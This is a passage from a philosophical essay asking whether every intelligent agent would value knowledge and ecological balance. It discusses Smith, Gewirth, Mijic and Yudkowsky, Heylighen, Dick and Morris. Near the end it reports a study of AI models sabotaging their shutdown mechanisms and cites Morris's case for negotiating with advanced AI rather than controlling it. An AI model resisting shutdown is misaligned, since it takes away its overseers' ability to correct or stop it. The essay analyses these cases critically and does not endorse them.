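The choice of kind matters for any claim about extraterrestrials. Philippa Foot similarly drew standards from the human species, but Smith objects that her conclusions then depend on the empirical fact that we are human. Her conclusions also wouldn't apply to a being of another species. Smith wants standards that any reflective agent could work out without empirical evidence. He traces the strategy back to Aristotle, and *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism as a whole is Aristotle's approach in new terminology.

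Smith moves from the standard to reasons by proposing that you have reason to do whatever your ideal counterpart would want you to do. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) treats this counterpart as an adviser rather than a model to copy. For example, suppose a man cares only about pleasure and pain, and can resist a chocolate only by pinching himself hard. His ideal counterpart needs no pinch and would eat an apple instead, because it brings more pleasure in the long run. But the counterpart might advise him to eat the chocolate if the pinch would hurt too much.

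### A desire to believe that grass is red

On Hume's view, an ideal agent can have any final desires. Smith tests this view with an agent that wants, for its own sake, to believe that grass is red. If grass is green, the agent can't both know the colour of grass and satisfy this desire. Yet an ideal agent is supposed to succeed at knowing and at satisfying its desires, whatever the world is like and whatever it wants. Smith concludes that the ideal agent, as Hume would have to describe it, is impossible.

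He solves this by giving every ideal agent another final desire, which is not to interfere with its own exercise of its capacity to know. This desire is strong enough to override nearly all the others. The agent may still want to believe that grass is red, but it wants even more not to interfere with its knowing, so it learns that grass is green. It hasn't failed at satisfying its desires, because doing that well means giving priority to the stronger ones. Similarly, someone who cares more about health than pleasure hasn't failed at this when they turn down an unhealthy meal.

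According to Smith, a follower of Hume could most plausibly reply that we should score agents on two separate scales, one for knowing and one for satisfying desires, and accept that a high score on one may mean a lower score on the other. We already judge decathletes this way. Muscle that helps them in the shot put slows them down in the 1500 metres, but nobody infers that the ideal decathlete must have a special desire that removes the conflict. Smith answers that we should accept such a divided ideal only if no other account would make the agent's mind more coherent, and he thinks adding the desire would do this.

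Agents can be coherent in other ways, though. The sand-counter has no desires about its own beliefs, so what it knows never conflicts with what it wants. Smith would call this luck. If the sand-counter had wanted to believe that there were a certain number of grains, it would have faced the same conflict as the agent that wants to believe grass is red. An ideal agent must be safe from such conflicts across a wide range of possible circumstances, a property Smith calls robustness.

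If the argument works, it establishes a final value that every ideal agent shares. But the agent values its capacity to know, which is not quite the same as valuing knowledge. It could maintain an excellent mind without investigating most questions. Smith does add that an ideal agent would want to develop and maintain its capacities and would use them at every opportunity.

That ideal is demanding. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, quotes Jessica Flanigan's list of things that can seriously incapacitate people, including alcohol, roller coasters, sleeping aids and falling in love. He adds that people tell him he would understand the world much better if he learned some econometrics. He very strongly wants not to spend any summers studying it, and it is hard to believe that he is making a mistake.

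### From the present self to everyone else

So far the ideal agent cares only about its present knowledge. But an agent exists over time, and what it does now can damage its later abilities. Smith imagines one agent that wants something to be the case next year whether or not it will still want this then, and so lays traps to frustrate its future self. He imagines another that doesn't care that it will soon lose the ability to get what it wants. Smith counts both as less than ideal now. An ideal agent therefore also has strong final desires to preserve its capacities and not to interfere with its later use of them.

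Smith thinks this can mean leaving the later self free to do badly. If the later self is capable of self-control, taking the choice away from it interferes with it. An ideal agent would presumably not keep itself ignorant of the harm in a cigarette just to stop its later self from smoking.

The extension to other agents is the most ambitious step, and Smith gives two arguments for it. The earlier one is that an agent directly controls only its present beliefs and desires. It can influence its own later beliefs and desires, but it can also influence other people's, so Smith considers it arbitrary to care only about its own. The later argument, in *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith, 2025), is that an agent is safe only by luck if its neighbours merely happen not to want to deceive or obstruct it. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must live among other ideal agents. All of them want every agent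 to have the two capacities, and each wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

Smith holds that what we have reason to do depends on what our ideal counterparts want. He infers that everyone has a reason to help others acquire these capacities and a reason not to interfere with them, and that beyond this we have reason to do whatever we like.

Unlike the arguments from usefulness, this conclusion covers every agent's ability to know. It is close to Tough's goal of profound knowledge, but a civilization could act on Smith's two reasons by educating its young and not deceiving its neighbours, without adding anything to an archive. Davis argues that not interfering is more important than helping, which would make leaving other knowers alone a civilization's first duty to them.

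### Missiles, neighbours and hearts

*A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (Bukoski 2016) objects to two assumptions behind the derivation. One is that an ideal agent has what it needs to remain ideal, as far as it can control this. Good things of other kinds often don't last, such as a good missile, which destroys itself when it hits its target. Bukoski argues that unless Smith can explain why agents are different, he has merely picked the description of agency that best suits the moral conclusions he wants.

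In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman argues that an agent's capacities have to keep working indefinitely. Even a missile's guidance system has to keep working until it has done its job, and an agent's job has no end point. She uses the philosopher Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that aim at an end point and activities that don't. Telling a joke is finished at the punch line, whereas people can stop spending time with friends but can't complete it. Lindeman puts realizing final desires in the second group, because people's final desires are for things like caring for their families and staying healthy.

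This is true of most human beings, but the sand-counter could finish its count. Lindeman might reply that its function as an agent is to satisfy whatever desires it has, so it should stay ready for new ones. But if it expects no new desires, it has nothing to gain by staying ready. She also holds that ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse, so on her view the sand-counter could shut itself down after counting the last grain without falling short as an agent.

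Bukoski also criticizes the comparison between other people and a later self. The obvious difference is that my later self will be me. Bukoski says that Smith has to show why this difference is irrelevant, and that simply assuming it is would build moral impartiality into the premises.

Lindeman thinks Smith can assume less. Agents depend on other people as well as on their own past selves, so an agent can damage its future directly or by harming someone it will later need. A villager who keeps a neighbour's daughter out of school may go blind because she never became the doctor who would have saved his sight. An agent that cares only about people who are likely to be useful would still run some risk, because even an ideal agent can't foresee whom it will need. Lindeman argues that only an agent that cares about everyone's capacities has done all it can to stay ideal.

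She admits in a note that helping people may also enable them to hinder the helper later. The daughter might become a doctor, or she might become a moneylender who takes the villager's land. If help can backfire, then caring about everyone doesn't guarantee the agent's future capacities, and an agent interested only in those capacities might do better by choosing whom to help. Lindeman says Smith still has to explain why help that backfires doesn't count as the agent undermining itself.

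In his 2024 restatement, Smith compares two theories by asking which makes ideal agents more robust. On Hume's theory, an ideal agent might be safe from others because their desires happen to fit with its own, because it is powerful enough to dominate them, or because they can't reach it. Any of these circumstances could easily have been different. On Smith's theory, the agent's neighbours are ideal too. A neighbour that lost its desire not to interfere would still recognize a reason to hold back and could use self-control to do so. The means of self-control may vary between species. In his 2018 lecture, Smith gives the example of a man who resists unhealthy food by picturing his mother's disappointed face, which wouldn't help an extraterrestrial that never had a mother.

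Robustness can't be the only test of a theory of reasons. If all anyone had reason to do was lie still, ideal agents would very reliably do what they had reason to do. Smith also judges a theory by how much it explains and how little it assumes, and he thinks his own is as good as Hume's in that respect.

A further difficulty is that an agent in Smith's community is safe from its neighbours because they care about it. An indifferent agent with ideal neighbours would be just as safe from them. Smith can deny that this agent is ideal, since it is itself a neighbour to the others, and they need it to care. But this makes the agent's quality depend on what others need from it and on which neighbours it has. Healthy lungs help a heart to go on beating, but they don't make it a better heart. If we judge agents as we judge hearts, by how well they do their own work, then an agent with good neighbours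 is lucky but no better as an agent.

Smith says he has shown only that his account is better than Hume's, and he leaves the question of whether it is the best one for another occasion. He also accepts that the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague in content and weight. He thinks more philosophy might make them more precise, but people would probably still need social rules to settle whatever stays vague.

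### Why be an agent?

Even if an ideal agent would want all this, we may wonder why anyone else should care. Bukoski argues that Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. The first is the best agent by the standards of agency, just as the best burglar is the best by the standards of burglary. The second is a fully rational counterpart, whose desires determine what we have reason to do. The two may want different things. Lindeman replies that a fully rational counterpart must be reliable about what is desirable, and that without a strong desire to protect its ability to know, it could be right about this only by luck.

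David Enoch objects to constitutivism in general that the standards of agency give reasons only to those who have some reason to be agents, just as the standards of burglary give reasons only to people who have some reason to be burglars. He imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but indifferent to the standards of agency. When a constitutivist points out that it is doing badly as an agent, it can answer that it is happy to be a shmagent. To criticize it, the constitutivist needs a reason to be an agent, and that reason can't come from the standards of agency, because the shmagent is questioning those standards. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* (2020), Enoch argues that Smith's version is also open to this objection.

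Luca Ferrero replies that agency isn't optional in the way burglary is. A burglar can step back from burglary and consider whether to go on with it, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is already exercising agency by weighing reasons and deciding what to do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may see no point in checkmate.

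Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, argues that people have greatly overestimated the shmagency objection because both sides mistake the source of agency's authority. According to Lindeman, he and Hille Paakkunainen both defend an appeal to the nature of reasons. If being a reason just is standing in some relation to the standards of agency, then no reason could exist independently of those standards, and a demand for one can't be met. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent, just as a visitor to a country can be subject to its traffic laws without having had a reason to go there. Enoch complains that this kind of reply answers a real question about what to care about with a remark about what the word "reason" means. Lindeman denies that the answer is merely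 linguistic.

Ferrero's reply is convincing when "agent" means only a being that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. The sand-counter must be an agent in this sense to decide anything, but it can decide a great deal without any strong final desire to protect its own knowing, let alone everyone else's. Smith derives such desires from a much richer ideal, which the sand-counter doesn't need in order to plan superbly. So inescapable agency seems to require few values, and an intelligent being could decline the richer kind that requires more. The appeal to the nature of reasons might avoid this problem, but only with an independent argument that reasons depend on the richer ideal.

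### Two narrower arguments about knowledge

Other constitutivists assume less about agency and still conclude that agents value some kind of knowledge. As Paakkunainen explains, J. David Velleman holds that every exercise of agency stems partly from a drive for self-understanding. This drive influences which of our desires we pursue and how we fit them together, because we are disposed to do what will make sense to us. If he is right, every agent wants at least to understand what it is doing, but it need not want to know about distant galaxies. Such a drive is also hard to attribute to Smith's fish, so Velleman's claim about all agents probably covers fewer beings than Smith's does.

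*A Reason to Know* (Leffler 2023) argues that even theories that base all our reasons on desire are committed to one desire that every agent has, and that this desire gives every agent a reason to know its surroundings. The argument draws on Fichte's thoughts on security from powerful and unpredictable forces of nature. This reason would cover much more than self-understanding, since an agent may need to know about storms, diseases and earthquakes. The argument offers less support for deriving ecological balance, because a village that wants to be secure from floods may protect the marsh that absorbs the water, or drain it and build a wall.

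### Gewirth's argument from what every agent needs

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave a different argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts not from an ideal agent but from what any agent must accept from its own point of view. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

1. I act for purposes that I want to achieve.
2. So I regard those purposes as good, at least in the sense that I think them worth acting for.
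3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other agents ought not to take them from me.
6. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth defines freedom as control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice, with knowledge of the relevant circumstances. Well-being has three levels. The most basic includes life, health and a reasonably steady mind. The next is keeping what one has, which theft and deception threaten. The highest is being able to achieve more, for which education is important. Gewirth concludes that an agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as its own, or contradict itself.

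Knowledge therefore appears twice in the argument, as part of free action and as a means of becoming more capable. In both places an agent needs it to pursue its purposes, as in Kornblith's argument. Gewirth adds a right, so if he is correct, an agent must look after its own knowledge and also refrain from deceiving other agents. But he gives no reason to value knowledge for its own sake.

Most of the criticism concerns step 5. Needing something, and hating the thought of losing it, doesn't obviously commit me to thinking that others ought to let me keep it. A gazelle that could reason would see its life as necessary to everything it wanted, and would do all it could to escape a lion, but it could still accept that the lion had no reason to spare it.

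Gewirth can reply that the "ought" in step 5 expresses only the agent's own point of view. The gazelle would then be saying that, given its purposes, the lion ought to leave it alone. This reading is easier to accept, but it weakens step 7. Each of two card players could say that, given her own purposes, the other ought to show her hand. Each can consistently admit that the other is entitled to say the same, but this admission gives neither player a reason to show her own cards.

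Gewirth's defenders, of whom Deryck Beyleveld is the most thorough, stress that no agent can be indifferent to freedom and well-being, because it needs them for every purpose. A card player, by contrast, can stop caring about a winning hand by losing interest in the game. This argument shows that every agent must oppose losing its freedom and well-being, but it doesn't yet show that an agent must think others have a reason not to take them away.

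### From agents' rights to ecosystems

If the argument succeeds, it has implications for how we treat the environment. Human beings can't act for long without breathable air, drinkable water and food, so a right to basic well-being covers these. People have this right because they are agents, regardless of when they are born. Gewirth discussed this in his essay *Human Rights and Future Generations* (2001). In 2015, Beyleveld, Marcus Düwell and Andreas Spahn used his theory to defend the political representation of future generations.

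One difficulty is that a society's choices about energy and land affect who meets whom, and so which people are born. If a wasteful policy leaves people in a later century short of water, those people might never have existed under a thriftier policy, so it is hard to say that the wasteful one made them worse off. A follower of Gewirth can answer that the right doesn't depend on whether the policy made them worse off. Whoever is alive then will need water to act, and people today can foresee this without knowing who will be alive.

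Of the three readings of ecological balance, this argument best supports using resources no faster than they regenerate, though it doesn't require quite that much. Later agents have a right to what they need, but not to any particular forest or shoal of fish. A society could exhaust a fishery without wronging its descendants if it left them another reliable source of food. It could also replace an old forest with a plantation, provided the plantation did everything that agents need a forest to do. And the argument doesn't require a society to have descendants. If all its members freely decided to have no children, and no other agents depended on the same resources, they could use up everything in their lifetimes.

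An agent's needs also depend on its body. Beings that lived on sunlight and minerals, on a planet with no other life, would have no ecosystem to protect. The principle could hold for them as it does for us, but it would imply nothing about ecological balance. Even for humans, it supports keeping ecosystems stable only where people depend on that stability, as they do with soil and climate.

The argument doesn't support valuing ecosystems for their own sake, because a forest isn't an agent. But it could be extended to include more animals. Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson argue that we can't be certain which beings are agents, and that we should take more care with a being the more likely it is to be one. Smith goes further and argues that we have reason to help every agent and not to interfere with it, whether or not it can understand reasons. He counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks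 as agents, and perhaps some insects. This is a reason to protect habitats, since a magpie can do very little of what it wants without somewhere to nest and feed.

But concern for individual animals can conflict with concern for ecosystems. A lion that kills a gazelle ends everything the gazelle could know or do. On Smith's view, we have some reason to prevent this, although stopping the lion would interfere with what it wants. Conservationists sometimes kill goats that people have brought to an island, to save plants that grow nowhere else. On Smith's view, the goats have a claim on us, but the plants matter only through the agents that use them.

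## Whether a widely useful means becomes a value in itself

Gewirth, like Kornblith, concludes that every agent needs knowledge to get other things. In 2008 the blogger Roko Mijic proposed that we deliberately go further and treat anything so widely useful as worth wanting for its own sake.

### Mijic's proposal

Mijic used the term "universal instrumental values" for means that nearly every agent would pursue, whatever its final goals. They are much the same as Omohundro's drives. He proposed that we adopt them as final values, and even that we get all our final values this way.

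Mijic thought his proposal was more objective than a list of intrinsic goods like the philosopher William Frankena's, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth and knowledge. He thought such a list was relative to the people who accept it, whereas anyone, including an extraterrestrial, could investigate which means serve most goals. Richard Hollerith, who took part in the same online debates, had a similar idea called goal system zero. Its two aims are to make whatever pursues goals more secure and robust, and to improve its model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology, so an agent with this system would want knowledge as an end.

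Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its risks, replied to Mijic on 22 August 2008 in the essay *Invisible Frameworks*. He points out that no action is universal, because whatever a button does, there is a possible mind whose only goal is not to press it. Most minds might press a button that gave them free energy, but "most" depends on how much weight we give to each possible mind.

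Yudkowsky also thinks the proposal would have absurd results. Almost any agent finds it useful to travel, but if we made travel an end for that reason, we would drive around even when we had nowhere to go. Mijic's examples were things like creativity, and Yudkowsky suspects that Mijic considered only means that humans already admire. A fixed rule for turning means into ends would have to apply to driving as well as creativity.

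Yudkowsky adds that the proposal counts the same benefit twice. Suppose a map is worth 2 units to a traveller because it makes her more likely to catch her train. If she now also values having maps for their own sake, at 2 units each, the map seems to be worth 4. She will then give up something worth 3 units to get it, which is a loss of 1 unit by her original values.

### A question that only some agents care about

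Yudkowsky's deepest objection is that a question can have a single correct answer without giving us a reason to change our values. If we fix a weighting of possible minds, there is a correct answer to how many would pursue something as a means, but that alone is no reason to adopt the proposal. The fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is about creatures who care whether heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. For them, "13 times 7" is a decisive argument against a heap of 91. We can agree with the arithmetic and still not care how many pebbles are in the heap.

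Yudkowsky argues that Mijic is in the same position as these creatures. The discovery that nearly every agent pursues something moves him because he already values universality. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could accept his figures and carry on. Yudkowsky doesn't object to valuing knowledge. He thinks Frankena's list is as objective as Mijic's count, because if we define health precisely, there is also one correct answer to how much of it a place has. Humans care about things like knowledge and health, and he doesn't think those values need support from a survey of possible minds.

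Mijic answered that Yudkowsky was setting an impossible test. If a moral theory is objective only when every possible mind would accept it, then no theory is objective, because a trivial machine could respond "I disagree" to all of them. This is a good reply to the point about buttons, since the same machine would also reject arithmetic. It doesn't help with the paperclip machine, which makes no mistake about the facts or about how to achieve its goal. Mijic then conceded that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which an agent could reject. He thought it might still be possible to identify a system of values that is special in some objective way, but asked who would care.

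### Agents with opposed aims

Mijic also reported an objection from someone he calls Carl. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and another wants the reverse. Knowledge and resources would help both, but each wants them for agents that share its own ends, and would prefer all agents together to be less capable if that served its ends better. Mijic replied that he was considering each agent in isolation, and that each would then reach the same view of what to do. They would agree only in the sense that two chess players agree when each thinks "I should win", since each agent would be pursuing ends that conflict with the other's.

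A later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, includes a similar example. Someone who wants to maximize happiness would press a button that gave his future self free energy, but someone who wants to minimize happiness would not press a button that gave the maximizer free energy. Another participant replied with payoffs for which the same first move suits agents with opposite goals, provided that each also makes the second move. The table applies these payoffs to changes in the level of a river that a miller wants high and a builder wants low.

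| | Whoever controls the river raises it | Whoever controls the river lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has studied the river | +1 | −1 |
| Someone has studied the river | +3 | −3 |

Whichever of the two will control the river should study it first, because knowledge lets the miller raise it by 3 instead of 1 and lets the builder lower it by 3 instead of 1. Knowledge of the river is therefore a convergent means for them. But if the miller has to decide whether to publish a study that the builder will use, he should keep it to himself, because she will lower the river by 3 with the study and by only 1 without it.

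Now suppose they don't know who will control the river, and the miller has a probability $p$ of doing so. If the study is published, whoever controls the river will be able to read it, and the expected change in level is $3p - 3(1-p) = 6p - 3$. If it isn't published, the expected change is $2p - 1$. Publication gives the higher expected level only if $p$ is greater than one half. So unless the odds are exactly even, one of them wants the study published and the other doesn't.

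Most pairs of agents are less opposed than these two. Two neighbours who want to avoid a flood would both gain from a public study because their ends overlap. But the formal results about convergent means don't establish that agents' ends overlap. They give a civilization a reason to protect its archive while it can use it, and perhaps to burn it when a hostile fleet arrives.

### How a means turns into an end

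People often come to value a means as an end, whether or not they have a reason to. A child who learns railway timetables to plan holidays may come to read them for pleasure as an adult, without needing to be persuaded by an argument.

An agent could also make such a change on purpose. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an artificial agent might alter its final goals to cooperate, bargain, make promises or resist blackmail more successfully. This requires that other agents can at least partly observe its goals. For example, a guild of scholars might share its discoveries only with people who love truth for its own sake, and be able to tell who they are. Someone who wants to get rich from the discoveries would then have a reason to acquire a sincere love of truth. The same person would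 have a reason to lose any love of truth if the guild admitted only people who were indifferent to it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how means could have become ends for living things without any such planning. An organism has to keep taking in resources and repairing itself, or it dies. Natural selection eliminates organisms that do this badly, but an animal that dies from eating a poisonous berry can't learn from the experience. Organisms have therefore evolved internal mechanisms that reject bad options in advance. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling these mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out the berry before the poison harms it. Mechanisms that evolved later often let animals avoid harm further in advance. An animal that can imagine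 the pain of stepping into a thorn bush will avoid the bush without first feeling the thorns.

The animal with the berry need not know anything about poison. It dislikes the taste, and would still dislike it if every bitter berry became harmless. Disliking bitterness was useful to its ancestors, but the animal doesn't avoid the taste because doing so is useful. In the terms used here, avoiding the taste is a final value.

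Heylighen's list of vicarious selectors includes the brain systems that regulate curiosity. Curiosity could be an evolved taste for information in the same way, and a rough calculation suggests when such a taste would be an advantage. Suppose a bird keeps finding unfamiliar objects, and inspecting each one uses 1 unit of energy. One object in ten hides food worth 15 units. A curious bird that inspects everything gains an average of 0.5 units per object. A calculating bird that inspects only the objects with food gains 1.4, minus the energy it uses to work out which ones they are. If that takes more than 0.9 units per object, the curious bird does better, even though it never considers what the information is for.

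Where only one object in twenty hides food, the curious bird loses an average of a quarter of a unit on each object it inspects, and selection would tend to make its descendants less curious. So this process produces curiosity only in some environments. It also produces a taste for whatever used to be useful, such as looking under leaves, and not necessarily a desire for knowledge in general. Human curiosity extends to prime numbers and distant galaxies, but the process doesn't guarantee that every curious species would have such wide interests.

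### Whether values and intelligence must evolve together

Heylighen uses this history to argue against the orthogonality thesis. He says that knowledge and values have evolved together in living things because both serve survival and growth. An animal's eyes, for example, pick out dangers and opportunities rather than providing a neutral picture of its surroundings.

Heylighen thinks any intelligence that deals with the real world must also be selective. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, far too many for any computer to examine. Outside chess, the possibilities are unlimited. An agent that tried to list them all and then rank them by a single goal would never act. It needs values to narrow its attention to what is relevant before it starts to reason, and he argues that a single fixed goal, such as making paperclips, can't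 provide this guidance.

Chess programs whose only goal is to win can beat the best human players by concentrating on promising moves instead of examining every possible game. Their methods for selecting these moves are elaborate but serve only that goal. The sand-counter could similarly learn what matters for counting sand. Heylighen can answer that the world is much less orderly than a chessboard, and that an agent will miss useful ideas if it ignores everything without an obvious connection to its goal. This is a good reason to expect intelligent agents to have wide interests, but the sand-counter could have them purely as means to counting sand.

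Heylighen's other main example is large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text that people have written. He considers them intelligent, but thinks they have no drive to survive and take their goals from their users. He argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them because they absorbed human values along with the human knowledge in those texts. This may explain why a model's answers tend to reflect human values, but a model trained on the writings of the pebble-sorting creatures would presumably absorb a concern for prime heaps instead. Heylighen's evidence therefore connects an agent's values with its history more than with its intelligence.

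### Dick's Intelligence Principle

Cultures can accumulate knowledge much faster than genes can change. In *The Postbiological Universe*, Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, adopts what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that maintaining, improving and passing on knowledge and intelligence is the "central driving force of cultural evolution", and that intelligence will be improved to the extent that it can be. He developed the idea for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Other civilizations may be thousands, millions or even billions of years older than ours, so culture would have had time to transform them. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, he suggests that we may live in a universe where artificial intelligence has succeeded biological beings.

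Encyclopedia.pub supports the principle with an argument from survival. The argument is that survival is the main force behind life, and knowledge and intelligence are now the most important factors in survival, so culture will develop towards more of both. But more of something essential for survival is not always better. Islanders who know their reef thoroughly may gain little from learning astronomy, and learning how to make a plague could shorten a civilization's life. A civilization may also reach ecological limits before it has improved its intelligence very far. Dick himself says that cultural evolution is poorly understood even on Earth and that its outcome is unpredictable, which is a reason to treat his principle as a working assumption.

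The pebble-sorting creatures show how such a principle can seem better supported than it is. Their nearest relatives build heaps of only two or three pebbles, with an occasional mistaken heap of nine, and fish build none. The creatures' own correct heaps have grown larger as their technology has advanced. They conclude that smarter minds make smarter heaps, and see no reason for the trend to end. But all their evidence comes from their own planet, and they chose the scale themselves. The same problem applies to people who rank species and cultures by how much they know and then find that intelligence and knowledge rise together.

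A culture can accumulate knowledge without anyone setting out to acquire it. Suppose the people of a fishing village copy whichever net caught the most fish last season. After a few centuries their nets are very good, and the village has in effect learned a lot about the habits of fish, although the villagers only wanted food. Dick's principle also doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome the trend. If improving intelligence means that machines replace the species that built them, members of that species can accept his forecast and still try to prevent it from coming true.

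### Whether a useful origin justifies a value

If people love knowledge because curiosity helped their ancestors survive, that would explain the love but would not clearly justify it. Those ancestors benefited from eating as much sugar as they could find, but their descendants can have good reason to resist the taste they inherited. Heylighen likewise says that vicarious selectors can go wrong, as when an animal eats a sweet but poisonous fruit.

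He also says that natural selection produced the desire to dominate others, which has led to wars and conspiracies. Organisms that competed for resources evolved a drive to acquire them and keep rivals away. If a useful origin were enough to justify curiosity, it would justify this drive as well. Anyone who accepts curiosity but rejects the drive to dominate must be relying on some further standard.

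The argument that the correct standard is whatever helps us survive would convince only people who already think survival is what matters, so Yudkowsky's objection to Mijic applies here too. Curiosity's usefulness today is a reason to keep it as a tool. People might keep it as an end in practice, because those who enjoy learning tend to learn more, but a drug that made them learn just as much without enjoying it would be just as useful.

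Learning that a value arose because it was useful doesn't discredit it either. Parents who learn that natural selection explains their love for their children don't usually conclude that they should love them less. Finnis could accept an evolutionary explanation of curiosity and still hold that curious people come to see that knowledge is good. The explanation doesn't confirm his view, since curiosity could have helped our ancestors find food whether or not knowledge is good in itself.

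### Morris on the prerequisites of intelligence

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, offers a more direct route from usefulness to universal values. Andréa Morris, a science journalist, argues that some of the goals on Bostrom's list are more than useful, because intelligence can't exist without them. Her model is Stuart Kauffman's theory of the origin of life, in which a set of chemicals sustains itself because its members help to produce one another. She claims that any minimal cognitive system likewise depends on three conditions that sustain one another:

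- **Autonomy:** the system's internal processes set its boundaries and allow it to form and pursue its own goals.
- **Knowledge acquisition:** it keeps taking in information and revising its model of the world.
- **Persistence:** it lasts long enough to go on doing this.

Morris argues that if any of these three fails, the others fail too, and that all other convergent goals emerge from or rely on them. She calls convergent goals the architecture of universal values. Power is not one of the three, and she thinks agents seek it only under particular pressures. She concludes that people should negotiate with advanced AI systems instead of trying to control them.

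The argument conflates three claims about knowledge: that every intelligent being acquires it, that every intelligent being wants it, and that every intelligent being wants it for its own sake. Human beings can't think without sodium in their blood, for example, but for most of history nobody had heard of sodium, let alone valued it. Someone who learns about it has a reason to keep enough of it in their blood, because they want to do things that require thinking, and this makes sodium an instrumental value. Hardly anyone would say that sodium is worth having for its own sake, although human thought requires it as much as it requires anything Morris lists.

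Her definition of knowledge acquisition is also very broad. She credits trees, slime moulds and economies with adaptive information processing. An economy takes in information and adjusts to it when grain prices rise after news of a bad harvest, but it has no wish to know about harvests. A broader definition makes it easier to believe that every intelligent system acquires knowledge, but acquiring knowledge in this sense is weaker evidence of what any of them values.

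Persistence raises a similar problem. An agent has to exist while it acts, but an agent that counts grains of sand may have no reason to go on existing once it has counted the last one.

Morris says that a system without autonomy is a preprogrammed tool and not genuinely intelligent. This claim depends partly on how he chooses to use the word "intelligent". Heylighen calls language models intelligent even though he thinks they have no goals of their own and no concern for their survival. He adds that their internal settings are fixed once training ends, so they take in new information only through the record of a conversation. If he is right, a system can solve hard problems while lacking at least one of Morris's conditions.

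Morris cites a 2025 report by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, of models sabotaging the mechanism meant to shut them down. This behaviour counts against Heylighen's claim that an AI system would do nothing to keep itself running. But a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is treating its survival as a means, like Omohundro's chess robot. A model that still resisted when it had no task left and expected no more would be better evidence of a final value.

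Morris also comes closer than Omohundro or Bostrom to deriving a kind of ecological balance. Humans are heterotrophs, organisms that live by consuming others, and she thinks this has led us to see ruthless competition as a natural part of intelligence. Plants and algae are autotrophs, which make their own food from sunlight or inorganic compounds. She says autotrophs make up about 80% of life on Earth by mass and thrive in stable, cooperative systems. She expects an advanced AI to choose similar self-sufficiency, because a stable existence helps with any long-term goal.

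Morris gives growing taller to reach the light as one example of how plants get resources without hostility, but a seedling in the shade of a taller tree may die. An agent can also make its own existence stable without keeping the ecosystems around it stable. For example, a self-sufficient machine that ran on sunlight would not need a forest and might have a reason to replace it with solar panels.

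## Whether only civilizations that respect ecological limits survive

Morris looked for ecological balance among the conditions that intelligence depends on. A more common argument looks for it among the civilizations that survive:

1. On a finite planet, a civilization's use of energy and materials can't grow forever.
2. A civilization that doesn't stop growing in time ruins what it depends on and collapses.
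3. So every civilization that lasts has kept its growth within ecological limits.
4. So every civilization that lasts values ecological balance.

In *A preliminary declaration of sustainability ethics*, Cairns (2003) states the first three steps bluntly, writing that unsustainable practices will stop and the only question is whether people will stop them or leave it to nature. He also drafts a pledge to esteem other forms of life, which is closer to the fourth step.

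### How long growth can continue

Energy is the clearest case for the first step, because nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how this heat affects a planet like Earth. It puts human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20.5 terawatts (trillion watts). Sunlight reaches Earth at 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole globe. Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the other 238 watts. Over the planet's whole surface, that comes to about 121,000 terawatts, or 5,900 times what people use.

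Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. If it continued to do so, the number of years $t$ until it equalled all the sunlight Earth absorbs would be

$$t = \frac{\ln 5{,}900}{\ln 1.02} \approx 440.$$

Earth would be uninhabitable before then. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If it has to give off twice as much heat, that temperature rises by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19, which would take Earth's average from 15 °C to about 70 °C. They cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The table applies their formula to several growth rates, starting from today's energy use.

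| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until waste heat alone warms Earth by 6 °C | Years until waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,200 | 8,700 |
| 1% | 630 | 870 |
| 2% | 310 | 440 |
| 3% | 210 | 290 |

Waste heat is a minor problem today. It contributes 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But cleaner or more efficient technology delays the limit only briefly. If every unit of energy produced a tenth as much heat, energy use growing 2% a year would reach the limit 116 years later. Solar panels add less heat than nuclear or fossil fuels because the planet would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But perfect panels covering the entire surface would supply only about 173,000 terawatts, and energy use growing 2% a year would reach that in less than 460 years.

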